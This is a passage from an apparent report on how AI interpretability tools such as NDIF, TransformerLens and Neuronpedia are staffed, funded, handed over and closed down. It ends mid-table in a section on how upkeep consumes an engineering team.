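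eDIF continues as a research project, but there seems to be no public confirmation that outside researchers can still run experiments on its server. Anyone in Europe who wants to rely on it should ask the team first.

### Who does the work

eDIF avoided much of the usual support work by choosing its users. Quotas, user roles and reserved time slots were only plans, and 16 hand-picked researchers were unlikely to abuse the server. An open service has to deal with all of this, while a library leaves some of it to its users.

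| Task | NDIF | TransformerLens |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Staff maintain sign-up and decide unclear cases of eligibility | No accounts |
| Quotas | Staff track use and share out GPU time | Users supply their own GPUs |
| Documentation | Staff, with outside contributors | Maintainers, with outside contributors |
| Failed jobs | Engineers, with help from other users on Discord and a forum | Larson, with help from other users on Slack |
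| Model requests | Engineers choose which models stay loaded | Contributors write adapters and Larson reviews them |
| Teaching | Outreach manager and Bau's research group | Mostly independent course authors |
| Abuse | Engineers and the supercomputer centre | Whoever owns the user's machine |

NDIF doesn't publish a division of duties, so its column is partly a guess from job titles. It lists three software engineers, a technical outreach manager, and five professors who lead the project. The engineers also develop nnsight, the server and the Workbench web app. A copy of NDIF's GitHub page, *National Deep Inference Fabric*, showed 98 open issues for those three products in April 2026. Not all of them were user-reported problems, but someone has to read each issue to tell which ones were.

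There is little sign that this team will grow. NDIF lists no open positions in *Get Involved* and expects future hires to be student assistants and students on work placements. It also welcomes unpaid contributors. Students can answer many questions well, but they graduate, and permanent staff then have to train their replacements.

TransformerLens depends even more on one person. Larson became its primary maintainer in February 2026, when Meyer needed to step back. After the release of version 3, Larson planned to spend a month on the remaining code contributions and new bugs, start a permanent user survey, and offer a call to anyone with a serious bug or an idea. An undated snapshot in SourcePulse's *TransformerLens by TransformerLensOrg* lists 36 proposed code changes in 30 days, so reviewing contributions is a large job. People outside the project do most of the teaching. The TransformerLens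 README links beginners to Nanda's guides and videos and to the exercises of ARENA, a training course in AI safety.

A team can estimate the hours it will need for answering questions by multiplying three numbers:

$$T = U \times n \times t$$

where $U$ is the number of active users, $n$ is how often each one asks for help in a year, and $t$ is the average time per answer. With 500 users, four requests each and half an hour per request, $T$ is 1,000 hours a year, or more than half of a full-time job. These inputs are guesses, but a pilot can measure all three. eDIF's published results don't include them.

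Good notebooks reduce $n$, and writing one takes the same effort for 16 readers as for 1,600. This makes them a suitable task for a team with an end date, but they need upkeep. nnsight changed to its current design in June 2025, midway through the eDIF pilot, so anyone who reuses notebooks from that time should rerun them before giving them to beginners.

### NDIF's training programme

NDIF's grant included a plan to spread user training and support across many universities. The award summary, which HigherGov reproduces, lists online modules, course materials and in-person workshops at several sites in the United States, which NDIF would develop with the Public Interest Technology University Network, a consortium of 63 universities and colleges. According to Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*, the idea is that students who attend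 a workshop become experts at their own institutions and support their colleagues there.

The most substantial result so far that outsiders can inspect is a course at Northeastern, which Bau Lab (2026) taught from January to April 2026. Each team had a doctoral student from another field, one or more computer science students and a mentor from the lab. The teams studied how language models represent concepts from the doctoral student's field and aimed to write a publishable paper. The slides, several notebooks and recordings of the first six lectures are public, so another university could teach much of the course, though finding a mentor for every team would be harder. The lab also invited students to take part in a study of what they learned, which may eventually provide better evidence than a satisfaction survey.

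NDIF advertises regular free workshops, but its *Get Involved* page describes only one, for undergraduate and graduate students, without a date or place. The project has also reached out to researchers at conferences. Its outreach manager, Emma Bortz, spoke at a 2025 workshop at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. A poster, *NDIF*, invites neuroscientists to collaborate.

There seems to be no public count of how many of the 63 partner institutions have held a workshop, how many people attended, or how many attendees went on to use NDIF. NSF has published similar counts for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a programme that gives US researchers access to AI computing. *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that the programme has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students since 2024. The same article describes NDIF in the future tense and gives no figures for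 its use.

### Is the support worth its cost?

One measure that would help a funder decide is the number of active users, which could mean people who completed at least one real experiment in the past month. For a workshop, the useful measure is how many participants are still running experiments three months later.

The number of completed jobs shows whether the service works, especially when reported alongside the failure rate and typical wait. It is a poor measure of how much research people do, because 144 patched runs count as 144 jobs if a researcher submits them separately but as one job if they run in a session. Counting projects instead avoids this problem.

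The best measure of benefit is the number of papers that researchers could not have produced without the service. It's also the hardest to establish, since authors who want to keep a free service have a reason to say they needed it. A funder can check their answers against the model they used and the hardware they already had. A paper that studies only Llama 3.1 8B probably didn't need NDIF, because its authors could have rented a single GPU cheaply. The measure also leaves out teaching, which may be valuable without leading to papers.

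A service with more applicants than places could get stronger evidence of whether it helps users by choosing at random among qualified applicants. If eDIF had done this, it could have compared what its users and the 13 people it turned away had accomplished a few months later. Because it chose partly on expertise, that comparison would now be biased in its favour. Groups of 16 and 13 would also be too small to detect anything but a large effect, so this method is better suited to a bigger service.

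The figures that projects actually publish are mostly of other kinds.

| Measure | Latest figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Active users of NDIF | None public | |
| Completed jobs on NDIF | None public | |
| Papers using NDIF or nnsight | More than 110 | How many needed the hosted service |
| Members of NDIF's Discord | More than 1,200 | How many run experiments |
| GitHub stars for nnsight | 891 in April 2026 | Whether those people ever installed it |
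| Downloads of TransformerLens | 19,775 a week in April 2026 | How many people are behind them |

The paper count on NDIF's home page comes closest to measuring benefit, but it counts papers for the service and the library together. NDIF asks users to email it about their publications, and has built software to find papers that cite or use its tools. In the same request, it could ask users what they would have done without NDIF, which would take almost no extra effort.

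Citations are a looser measure of use, because researchers also cite tools they don't use. Heithoff and colleagues, for example, cite pyvene and baukit only as alternatives to the system they built. NDIF advertises more than 1,000 research citations on its beta site, roughly nine times the number of papers on its home page, but doesn't explain how it counted the citations.

Downloads measure the number of users even less accurately. The TransformerLens figure, from DepScope's *transformer_lens*, dates from 17 April 2026, the day version 3.0 came out. According to PyPI Stats, a site that reports downloads of Python packages, downloads jump when a project releases a new version because mirror sites copy it automatically. Version 0.8.4 of nnsight has 25 files for different systems, so each mirror that copies the full release adds 25 downloads. Automated tests can also download a package every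 time they run. Long-term download trends can still show whether interest in a library is growing, and maintainers have few alternatives because they can't see who runs their code.

For a hosted service, a funder can go further and estimate what each additional paper costs:

$$\text{cost per additional paper} = \frac{C}{P \times q}$$

Here $C$ is the yearly cost, $P$ is the number of papers a year that use the service, and $q$ is the share of those papers that needed it. The earlier estimate for eight H200s was $482,000 a year. If 40 papers a year use them and half of those papers needed the service, each additional paper costs about $24,000 in GPU time. If only a tenth needed it, each additional paper costs about $120,000. Staff costs are extra. The funder can compare the result with a $5,000 grant of cloud credits.

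## Paying for upkeep after the first grant, and handing a tool over

TransformerLens has changed lead maintainers and kept going. At the end of March 2024, Joseph Bloom, the researcher behind SAELens (a library for training and using sparse autoencoders), asked Bryce Meyer to become primary maintainer. Meyer, a software engineer with almost 15 years' experience and no research background, began part-time that April. Nanda, who created TransformerLens, wrote in 2025 that he hadn't been involved for a while.

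In his first month, he and the project's contributors dealt with all the open pull requests (proposed code changes), many of which had been waiting a long time. They merged about 30, from about 20 people. Volunteers had evidently been willing to write code for the library, but nobody with the authority to accept it had found the time.

Meyer also discovered that earlier releases had renamed or removed features without a proper warning. He didn't know how many, and thought that finding out would be a poor use of time. Instead, he declared a new major version and promised that from then on only a major version could remove anything. The promise still held after the next handover, and two features that Meyer marked for removal in 2024 stayed in the library until version 3.0, almost two years later.

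### Two months of money

The 2025 appeal on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects, asked for $10,000 to pay Meyer for two months and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. With $30,000, Meyer could manage the library for the rest of the year. Nanda gave $13,000, exactly the amount of the two-month request, according to Manifund's list of donations. Nanda declared a conflict of interest because several of his own projects would benefit. Meyer later reported that a funder, whom he did not name, had paid for full-time development to the end of the year.

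These are small sums for software that many people depend on. A commenter on the appeal counted more than 500 public code repositories that used TransformerLens, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. A payment of $60 per repository would have covered the full $30,000. But the repositories' owners could use the library without paying, and none had a particular reason to pay first.

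The sums also understate the cost of the work. Austin Chen of Manifund estimated that three to four weeks of good software engineering would cost $10,000 to $20,000 on the open market. At that rate, two months would cost roughly $22,000 to $58,000. If Meyer worked full-time for his $10,000, he was donating more than half of his labour. A team that budgets for a successor should use the market price, because the next person may not be able to afford to work for so much less.

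### What made the second handover work

Meyer handed TransformerLens to Larson in February 2026, during the largest redesign in the library's history. Larson's account explains why the project didn't stall. The two had worked together on complex projects at a previous employer, and Larson had followed the redesign since the summer of 2025 and contributed code since the autumn. Meyer stayed available for questions while Larson finished the release, and the project still lists both as maintainers.

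A project can easily copy some of this by bringing in a second engineer months before the first one leaves and giving that person real work to review and release. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year including overheads, which is a guess at a typical cost, four months of overlap would cost about $67,000. That is about five times what Nanda gave.

The rest was luck, since Bloom happened to know Meyer, and Meyer happened to know an engineer with ten years' experience who was free to take over. The appeal had also paid for a second contributor, which is a sensible way to prepare a successor, but someone else became the next maintainer. There is no sign of an open search in either case, and Larson's announcement doesn't mention a salary or a grant. If Larson had to stop suddenly, Meyer could perhaps return for a while. The test suite and adapter guide would help a newcomer take over, but the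 project would still have to find one, and probably some money as well.

### NDIF's award and its last day

NDIF has far more money than TransformerLens, but its grant has a fixed end date. The $9 million award that NSF announced runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028, according to HigherGov's copy of the federal data. NSF initially committed $1,609,400 and had raised the total to $6,191,643 by August 2025, the date of HigherGov's latest entry. That left about $2.8 million of the announced sum uncommitted, though NSF may have released more since.

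The award averages $2.25 million a year. It pays for people, software and training, while NSF supports the Delta and DeltaAI supercomputers through separate awards (NCSA, *NSF Awards Additional $9.8 Million for Delta, DeltaAI*). NDIF therefore has to renew both its funding and its access to computing, and either could end while the other continues.

NDIF seems to have no public plan for after April 2028, about 17 months away, though the project may well be discussing one. In 2025, its external strategy advisory board included staff from two supercomputer centres, NCSA and the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Such centres could plausibly run NDIF in the long term, because they already employ people to keep machines running.

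Maintaining a smaller service with two engineers at $200,000 each and one rented node of eight H200s at $482,000 would cost about $880,000 a year, or 39% of the current project's average. With donated supercomputer time instead of the rented node, it would cost about $400,000. These estimates exclude teaching, new features and the professors' research, and two engineers couldn't offer support around the clock.

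NSF has recently paid to turn comparable pilots into lasting services. One of its programmes has a category called "Transition to National-Scale Operations", according to an NSF list of awards. The National Science Data Fabric, a pilot for sharing scientific data, received $9 million under a similar heading for September 2026 to August 2029, according to AI Analytics, a site that republishes award records. The University of Tennessee leads that project. OpenGrants lists the other partners as MLCommons, an industry consortium, and three academic institutions, including the Texas centre.

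This precedent is encouraging for NDIF, but it also shows that running a service isn't necessarily cheaper than building it. The data fabric will receive $3 million a year, more than NDIF's average, but only for three years, after which it will need another award.

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is another possible home. NSF says that NDIF uses NAIRR resources and that NAIRR is moving from a pilot to a sustained national service. According to *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a post on Granted's commercial blog about grants, NSF announced a five-year, $35 million agreement for NAIRR on 1 September 2026. The pilot's authorisation had run out in January, so the programme went about eight months without a long-term commitment. A team of four might lose half its members to other jobs during a gap that long, even if an established national programme might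 be able to wait.

### How Neuronpedia and SAELens pay their way

Neuronpedia began in 2023 with much less secure funding. Lin built a working demonstration before asking anyone for money. Chen gave him $2,500 for it, and another funder gave $25,000. When a three-month grant was about to run out, Lin wrote in a post that he had paid for servers and other bills himself. By 9 February 2024, the earlier funding was gone and he was paying for the whole project.

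His budget at that point is one of the few public ones for a tool of this kind. Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders* puts the cost of a year at $250,000:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Taxes | $90,000 a year |
| Servers, databases and similar | $3,000–$5,000 a month |
| Contractors and other help | $3,000 a month |
| Lin's living costs | $5,000–$7,000 a month |

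Servers made up only 14% to 24% of the total. The share is probably higher now, because Neuronpedia mostly served GPT-2 small at the time, which could run on ordinary processors. Most of the money went to one person, who worked more than 70 hours a week doing the programming, design, support and fundraising. Lin described the budget as close to the minimum and said twice as much would be ideal.

The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supported work on AI risk, then gave Neuronpedia a grant. Later in 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) recommended $133,000 for Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia and SAELens. The money was to go through Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor, meaning a charity that receives donations for projects that aren't charities themselves. Because the grant was for general support rather than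 for a named new feature, Decode could more easily spend it on upkeep.

Decode doesn't appear in the main list of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Decode may not have applied, and the list leaves out some recommendations, so the fund didn't necessarily turn it down. But the omission means that nobody should treat the 2024 grant as regular income. Public donations haven't replaced the grant either. The project's donation page, *Decode*, shows a single donor, David Chanin.

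Chanin also works on SAELens. When Curt, the member of Decode with the main research background, decided to leave, Nanda asked Chanin to apply for money to get involved. Nanda funded the request in full, as he explains in Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research Projects*. The list of Nanda's donations gives the amount as $6,800. Nanda considered Lin an exceptional engineer but thought the project also needed someone who understood the research. If the team behind a scientific tool loses that knowledge, it is less able to judge which new methods to support, even if the servers run perfectly.

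Decode Research had to raise money separately for the computing it needed to generate dashboards. According to a comment in Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*, Decode had other funds, but none were for this task. Raising money separately for each need takes time, and one person at Decode was already doing most jobs.

Funders can also close. EA Funds has announced that it is closing the Long-Term Future Fund and launching a Transformative AI Fund with full-time staff. The new fund is meant to provide early-stage money quickly and to tolerate failure. That suits somebody with a prototype. It is a less obvious fit for an eight-year-old library that needs $150,000 a year to stay correct, although the fund might still support one.

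Larger grants also tend to favour new research. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* advertises a Schmidt Sciences programme that offers projects $300,000 to $1 million over one to three years to develop new ways of detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour in AI models. The call isn't for maintenance, but researchers who win a grant and rely on nnsight or TransformerLens could budget for a few weeks of an engineer's time on the library. If ten projects each paid $15,000, they would cover most of a maintainer's salary, though somebody would have to organise this before the proposals were submitted.

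### How long scientific software lasts

No one seems to have studied how many interpretability tools survive, but researchers have counted surviving tools in biology, where small academic teams have published software and web services for decades.

Mangul, Mosqueiro and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges and recommendations to improve the installability and archival stability of omics computational tools*, checked the web addresses of 36,702 software resources from papers published between 2005 and 2017. (Omics is the large-scale study of genes, proteins and similar data.) Almost 28% were no longer accessible at the published address. They also tried to install 98 tools. About half were easy to install, and 28% couldn't be installed because of problems in the software.

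The first figure is an imperfect measure of survival because some resources had probably moved to a new address, and a page that still loads may offer software that no longer works. The installation test better measures what users care about, although 98 is a small sample. Papers whose tools were easy to install also received more citations. This may be because easy installation attracts users, but well-funded teams may also be better at both writing installers and doing research that people cite.

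For hosted services, the best evidence is *On the lifetime of bioinformatics web services* by Kern, Fehlmann and Keller (2020). They visited 2,396 web tools repeatedly over 133 days. Of these, 31% always worked, 48.4% worked some of the time and 20.6% never did. About 90% of the tools from 2019 and 2020 were accessible, compared with about 50% of those from 2010. If older tools had started out as reliable as newer ones, this would mean a loss of about 6% a year:

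$$0.90 \times 0.94^{\,9.5} \approx 0.50$$

Kern and colleagues also tried to rescue 47 recent tools that had never been accessible during the test, and 24 of them (51.1%) came back. So the owners of many of these services could fix them once they knew about the problem. With an automatic alert, they would have known sooner.

Interpretability tools probably age faster than these averages suggest. A service with eight H200s costs over $1,300 a day, while a biology website may run for years on one cheap server. An interpretability library that isn't updated also loses users as the field moves to newer models, but a tool for comparing DNA sequences can stay useful unchanged. However, the biology samples include many tools with hardly any users, whereas TransformerLens and nnsight both have plenty.

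### Endings without an announcement

Interpretability tools seldom seem to be formally discontinued. In March 2024, OpenAI's Superalignment team released Transformer Debugger, a program for investigating the behaviour of small language models. OpenAI dissolved the team two months later. People who had copied the code could keep using it but could no longer expect the team to fix it. Anyone who adopts a company's research tool should find out whether a department is responsible for it or only the people who wrote it.

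Data can more easily outlast the team that made it. Neuronpedia's first version combined data and code from OpenAI's Superalignment work with data from Neuroscope, an earlier site by Nanda (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). According to the same post, Neuronpedia started as a game in which players wrote explanations of what neurons do. It collected over 10,000 explanations, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin closed the game in early 2024 because it served one narrow research question and he wanted to support many. Small teams are often right to close a working project for this reason.

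A volunteer service like Petals can also fail without anyone deciding to close it. If the last volunteer hosting layer 40 switches off their computer, the whole model stops working, even though the software is fine. Without a paid operator, there may be nobody to tell the users.

A well-funded company can still withdraw a tool. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* called Ember the company's flagship platform and said that Goodfire would develop it in partnership with customers. Investors put $50 million into the company, several times NDIF's award, but Goodfire remains free to drop a product or stop offering it to outsiders if its customers want something else. Academic users, who pay little or nothing, have almost no influence over that decision.

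### Who could take over

| Route | Who pays | What probably fails first |
|---|---|---|
| Host university | The university, or new research grants | The engineers' jobs |
| Foundation | Donors, often for a year or two at a time | Continuity between grants |
| Government institute | The institute's public budget | Features that only outsiders need |
| Company that needs the tool | The company | Free access, or releases to the public |
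| Merger into an upstream project | That project's maintainers and sponsors | Research features with few users |
| Orderly freeze | Almost nobody | Support for new models, then installation |

Universities are good at keeping web pages online and employing professors, but less good at keeping engineers, whose posts often end with the grant and who can earn more elsewhere. If a university offers to host a tool, the team should ask for a named engineer with part of their working hours set aside for fixing bugs and other upkeep.

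Foundations can act quickly, as Nanda's two-month grant shows, and they can fund people who have no institution. Their weakness is that a project can run out of money between grants. A reserve of six months' costs would reduce that risk, but donors often prefer to see their money spent. Such a reserve would have been $125,000 on Neuronpedia's 2024 budget.

The UK AI Security Institute wrote vLLM-Lens because its own researchers needed it, which is the strongest reason for any organisation to maintain a tool. But outsiders who need something the institute's researchers don't, such as access to more than the residual stream, may have to add it without help. A change of government or of research priorities could also end the institute's work on the tool.

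A company has similar incentives and usually more engineers. IBM's work on vLLM Hook and Goodfire's modifications to SGLang served the companies' own purposes. The licence is the most important term in a handover, because if the code is already public under an open licence, the company can stop contributing or keep its later improvements to itself, but it can't take back what it has released.

Merging a tool into an upstream project may be the cheapest option in the long run, because the upstream developers would then make the repairs. If Hugging Face accepted a set of standard hook points into Transformers, along with tests for them, a developer who changed what a layer returns would see a test fail before the release and have to fix the problem. At present, the maintainers of interpretability libraries find out after the release. It would be difficult to persuade Hugging Face to accept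 the extra work, since few of its users study activations. Hugging Face could also remove the hook points later if they slowed the library down.

TransformerLens has done something like this on a small scale. In spring 2024 it briefly included a class called HookedSAETransformer, for inserting sparse autoencoders into a model. Meyer removed the feature from version 2.0 and sent its users to SAELens, which focuses on sparse autoencoders. TransformerLens then had less to maintain, but the feature's users depended on SAELens, which later needed outside money to bring in a researcher. Someone still has to maintain a feature after it moves, so the team that hands it over should check that the new owner can afford to.

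A freeze suits tools that belong to a finished piece of research, for the same reason that pinning does. It makes less sense for a library people use in current work, because they will keep reporting bugs and asking for models, and some will build new projects on code that nobody is checking.

None of these routes is safe alone, so it is better to combine them where a team can. For a library, two maintainers with different employers would give more protection than one maintainer with a larger grant. For a service, similar protection comes from publishing the server code and having another group install it. eDIF is such an installation of NDIF's code, though its hardware is much too small to replace NDIF's.

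### Closing in good order

While it was still growing, Neuronpedia did much of what a sound closure requires. In March 2025 it released its code and more than four terabytes of data, including over 50 million explanations, so other people can run their own copy. To prepare, Lin's team put most major changes on hold for two months while they dealt with security, tidied the code and wrote documentation. Lin still named poor documentation and structure as the biggest risk. Two months is a useful minimum for a team to schedule, and the time is much easier to find while the engineers who wrote the code still work there.

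A team that has to close a tool can take these steps:

1. **Set the date early.** Users of a hosted service may be partway through a paper or a doctorate, so a year's notice is reasonable. For an award that ends on 30 April 2028, the team should know by April 2027 whether it has a successor or more money. If it doesn't, it should tell users then.
2. **Stop taking on new commitments.** The team closes registration for long projects and stops adding models, but it keeps fixing faults that give wrong results. A silent error in the last version will stay there for good.
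3. **Offer a replacement and test it.** For NDIF's users, this would mostly mean running nnsight on rented GPUs. A guide should take one real experiment from the hosted service to a rented machine and show that the numbers agree.
4. **Let people take their data.** Users need time to download saved activations and results, and large files may take days. The team should publish shared datasets in a common format, with a description of the model and software versions that produced them.
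5. **Make a final release.** It should pin every dependency and include a container, which is a package that holds the tool together with the exact software it needs. The tests should come with stored outputs from a few small models, so that someone in 2032 can tell whether a revived copy still works.
6. **Deposit the code in an archive.** GitHub pages can disappear with their owner's account. Zenodo, a research archive run from CERN, gives each deposit a permanent identifier that papers can cite.
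7. **Transfer or lock the names.** Somebody has to control the web domain and the right to publish new versions of the Python package. If the domain lapses, a stranger can buy it and collect API keys from old notebooks that still send them. An abandoned package account is worse, because an attacker who gets into it could send harmful code to everyone who updates.
8. **Shut down the servers last.** The team cancels all API keys, deletes personal data it no longer needs and ends the GPU contract. It leaves a plain web page with the closing date, the archive's address and the replacement. nnsight should also get a final update, so that a remote request returns this information instead of a connection error.

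The first seven steps need engineers who know the system, so a team has to do them before its contracts end. For a small service, two engineers for three months would cost about $100,000 at the rate assumed above. If a grant has no line for this, the money will have to come out of the final year's budget for new features, and the lead engineer should tell the funder well before then.

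## Choosing what a time-limited engineering team should build

A team that knows from the start when it will end can avoid much of this trouble by choosing work that it can finish or that someone else has already agreed to continue. The best-known model for such a team is the focused research organization (FRO), a non-profit funded for a fixed number of years to produce a specific public tool or dataset.

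### How the FRO model works

Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research in 2021 to launch and oversee focused research organizations (FROs). They write in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* that they looked for projects that 10 to 30 full-time employees could complete in three to seven years for $20–50 million. Each FRO works on one bottleneck, such as the cost of mapping the brain's wiring. Convergent urges its teams to plan their exit from the beginning. The tool can go to a permanent foundation (a ".org"), a state-supported service (a ".gov") or a company (a ".com"). Convergent has raised almost $400 million for almost a dozen FROs, or very roughly $35 million each.

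At first, many proposals set specific numerical milestones years ahead, as the US defence research agency DARPA does in its contracts. This proved too rigid for research, so the founders now advise teams to keep one overall aim, revise their near-term goals several times a year, and set points at which they decide whether to continue. The founders also think most science doesn't need an FRO, so Convergent looks for gaps that universities, companies and government labs can't fill.

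### The Lean FRO

The most relevant FRO for a software team works on Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Leonardo de Moura released Lean in 2013. For several years from 2015, he and one student, Sebastian Ullrich, wrote all its code, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). The two founded the Lean FRO under Convergent in July 2023 to make Lean faster, easier to use, better documented and financially self-sustaining.

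Donations to Lean FRO with public amounts total about $12.3 million. Sloan Foundation's *Convergent Research* (2023) records a grant of nearly $2 million, and Simons Foundation International gave $5 million. Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave another $5 million in 2025. He also gave $5 million for Mathlib, Lean's library of formalised mathematics, but the total excludes this because it supports a separate organisation (Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets founder Alex Gerko*). Harmonic, which relies on Lean to check its AI model's answers, gave $300,000 (*Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*).

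Amazon then promised long-term support in July 2026. Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language* calls this the largest single donation in the FRO's history but doesn't give the amount, which presumably exceeds $5 million.

Lean FRO describes its staff as a global team of researchers and engineers but doesn't say how many there are. At $200,000 a year each, the $12.3 million would pay for about 12 people for five years. De Moura, the chief architect, also has a post at Amazon, although Convergent says FROs have full-time executives. Amazon may be paying for his work on Lean, but his post there is one more way the project depends on a single company.

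Lean FRO has delivered a lot, including a new compiler and a proof-automation tool called `grind`, but some of its work is late. It promised a code formatter and support for stack-allocated objects, which make programs faster, by July 2026. Its plan for September 2026 to February 2027 still lists both as future work, and the team expects to start implementing stack-allocated objects only in 2027. In the same plan, the team switches from yearly to six-month roadmaps because the field is changing too fast. It also declines to build a debugger, which users keep asking for, arguing that AI agents are already good at finding bugs.

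The FRO will disband after five years, around July 2028, and become a non-profit foundation like those behind the Rust programming language and Linux. Sloan described this plan in 2023, but the current six-month roadmap has no item on the transition. A foundation would still have to raise money. The Rust Foundation's *How We Invested in Rust in 2025* introduces an annual report on its finances and a three-year strategy, so the Rust Foundation expects to keep spending.

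It's hard to tell how much of Lean's success comes from the FRO. Lean's online forum already had more than 5,000 members in November 2021, and that autumn a donor gave Carnegie Mellon University $20 million for a centre focused on Lean. AI companies then discovered that they could use Lean to check their models' proofs, which would have raised demand with or without the FRO. De Moura says the project couldn't run without the money, because a larger community expected a better product. This is a good argument for funding engineers, but a well-run university centre or company team might have used the same money equally well.

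Lean is also an unusually favourable case. Amazon, Harmonic and other companies need it for their own products, while the main users of interpretability libraries are researchers with small budgets. The Lean team controls the language it works on, whereas interpretability tools depend on other people's software.

One of the few other software examples is [C]Worthy, an FRO that builds models to estimate how much carbon the ocean removes from the air. It works with CarbonPlan, an established non-profit, to package and distribute the models. Marblestone and Gamick wrote in autumn 2025 that the first FROs were just reaching their transitions, so nobody yet knows how well FRO software lasts.

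### NSF's Tech Labs, now X-Labs

NSF previewed a programme for independent research teams in December 2025 under the name Tech Labs. It renamed the programme X-Labs and in May 2026 announced $1.5 billion for it over ten years. Teams first get up to $1.5 million for a planning phase of 9 to 12 months. The best teams then receive up to $50 million a year for two to three years and can apply for renewal. If NSF spreads the money evenly over the ten years, it can fund only three teams at a time at the maximum rate.

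NSF's rules suit an FRO well. Each full-scale team must control its own hiring, spending and intellectual property without approval from a parent institution, and NSF pays when the team reaches agreed milestones. Most university labs would have to become independent to qualify.

They suit interpretability tools less well. NSF excludes proposals whose main purpose is a testbed or data centre, which would probably rule out a hosted service like NDIF. It also excludes incremental improvements, so a team that proposed to keep an existing library up to date would have little chance. Proposals must also fit one of the five topics NSF has announced: scientific instruments, quantum systems, AI for physical systems, biological sequences and the physical limits of computation. On 7 December 2026, NSF named the first seven teams it intends to fund, one of them from Convergent, and all seven work on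 scientific instruments.

Nobody seems to have publicly proposed an FRO devoted to interpretability software. Convergent comes closest, because Marblestone and Gamick say they are investigating how FROs could help control AI systems. They also helped ARIA, a British research funding agency, review nearly 100 FRO applications. Five founding teams entered a six-month residency, and their concepts include hardware for governing AI. In September 2026, NSF asked the public to suggest further X-Labs topics, which gave anyone with a strong case for interpretability tools a way to make it.

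### Four questions to answer before starting

A team can test each candidate project with four questions:

1. What will exist on the last day? The answer has to be specific enough for an outsider to check. "A better library" is too vague, but "these 34 hook points work on these 20 model families" is fine.
2. Who outside the team will test it, and what result counts as a pass?
3. What work will recur after the release, in hours, GPUs and money?
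4. Who has agreed in writing to do that work and pay for it?

If nobody has agreed to maintain the tool, the team can look for an owner, reduce the recurring work until the tool can safely be left as it is, or choose another project. The team should start with the fourth question, because negotiating with a university or company can take longer than writing the software. The answer needs to include a person's name and a budget, because saying "the community will maintain it" means that nobody has agreed yet.

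### Five candidates

A standard for hook points would be a short technical document with a test suite. The residual stream after layer 5 is currently `blocks.5.hook_out` in TransformerLens and `layers_output[5]` in nnterp. The standard would give each activation a common name and specify its exact place in the computation, the order of its dimensions, and whether it may include changes such as centring. It would also cover awkward cases, such as models that place normalisation elsewhere in the layer.

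The test suite, known as a conformance suite, would contain small models with stored activations. A tool would pass at a hook point if

$$\max_i \lvert a_i^{\text{tool}} - a_i^{\text{reference}} \rvert < \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the tolerance, perhaps 0.0001 with 32-bit numbers. It would also have to change each activation and get the right output. The small models should have normalisation scales other than 1 and dropout in their settings, because test models without these let faults through in TransformerLens. Calling the standard finished would require at least two tools from different organisations to pass every test. The upkeep is light, since the document needs to change only when a new kind of architecture appears. The risk is that nobody adopts it, so the team should get two library maintainers to agree to help write it before it hires anyone.

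The team can define a library as finished when it supports a fixed list of model families on stated versions of PyTorch and Transformers. An outside researcher could then use it to reproduce three published experiments, one on a model the team never used during development. But the library would still need upkeep, and a new one would compete with TransformerLens and nnsight for contributors. The team would usually do better to contribute to one of those projects, if its current maintainers agree to review and take over the work.

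A plug-in for an inference engine needs a test that checks whether it mixes up requests. The tester sends a prompt alone and saves its activations, then sends it again among thirty other prompts, some starting with the same text and some with interventions. The two sets of activations should match, apart from rounding. The tester repeats this with prefix caching on and with the model split over several GPUs. The plug-in is finished when it passes on one named version of vLLM and slows the engine by less than an agreed amount, such as 25%.

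After that, each vLLM release can break it. The team could help most by persuading the vLLM developers to accept a small, documented interface that lets plug-ins see which rows belong to which request. If vLLM's own test suite covered that interface, vLLM-Lens, interp-engine and future plug-ins could all rely on it. If the developers refuse, the plug-in needs an owner who uses it every day.

Installable server software is ready when a systems administrator who has never spoken to the team can use the guide to install it on an unfamiliar cluster, without administrator rights, and run a reference experiment by the end of the second day. Outside security testers should also try to read another user's data and damage the shared model. NDIF already publishes server code, but the eDIF pilot showed that it lacked a version for supercomputers, a way to put two small models on one GPU, and automatic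 alerts. A team could finish these improvements if NDIF agrees to merge them. But the team can't safely abandon a server that runs strangers' code, because new security holes will appear in the software it depends on.

A hosted service needs continued work even after it has met a target for a month. The team could, for example, promise that 95% of jobs will start within ten minutes, and publish the results. Unless an operator has signed a commitment to keep the service running, the team should offer only a pilot with a closing date that users know before they sign up.

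| Candidate | People needed for upkeep (guess) | Most plausible owner | Can it stay unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook-point standard and tests | 0.25 | Maintainers of the libraries that adopt it | Yes, for existing architectures |
| Library | 1.5 | An existing library's maintainers | Yes, for old models |
| Engine plug-in | 1 | vLLM, or an organisation that uses it daily | Only with an old engine |
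| Server software | 1.5 | NDIF, or institutions that run copies | No, because of security |
| Hosted service | 2 to 4, plus GPUs | A funded operator | No |

Given these answers, the standard is the best first project, and an official interface in vLLM is a good second one. Both could reduce upkeep for existing tools. The server improvements come next if NDIF wants them. A new library or service should wait until somebody has agreed to take responsibility for it.

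### How maintenance uses up a team

Suppose a team has $N$ engineers, and each tool it releases needs $m$ of them for upkeep. After $k$ releases, the number left for new work is

$$N - km$$

With eight engineers and 1.5 per tool:

| Tools released | Engineers on upkeep | Engineers left for new work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 |
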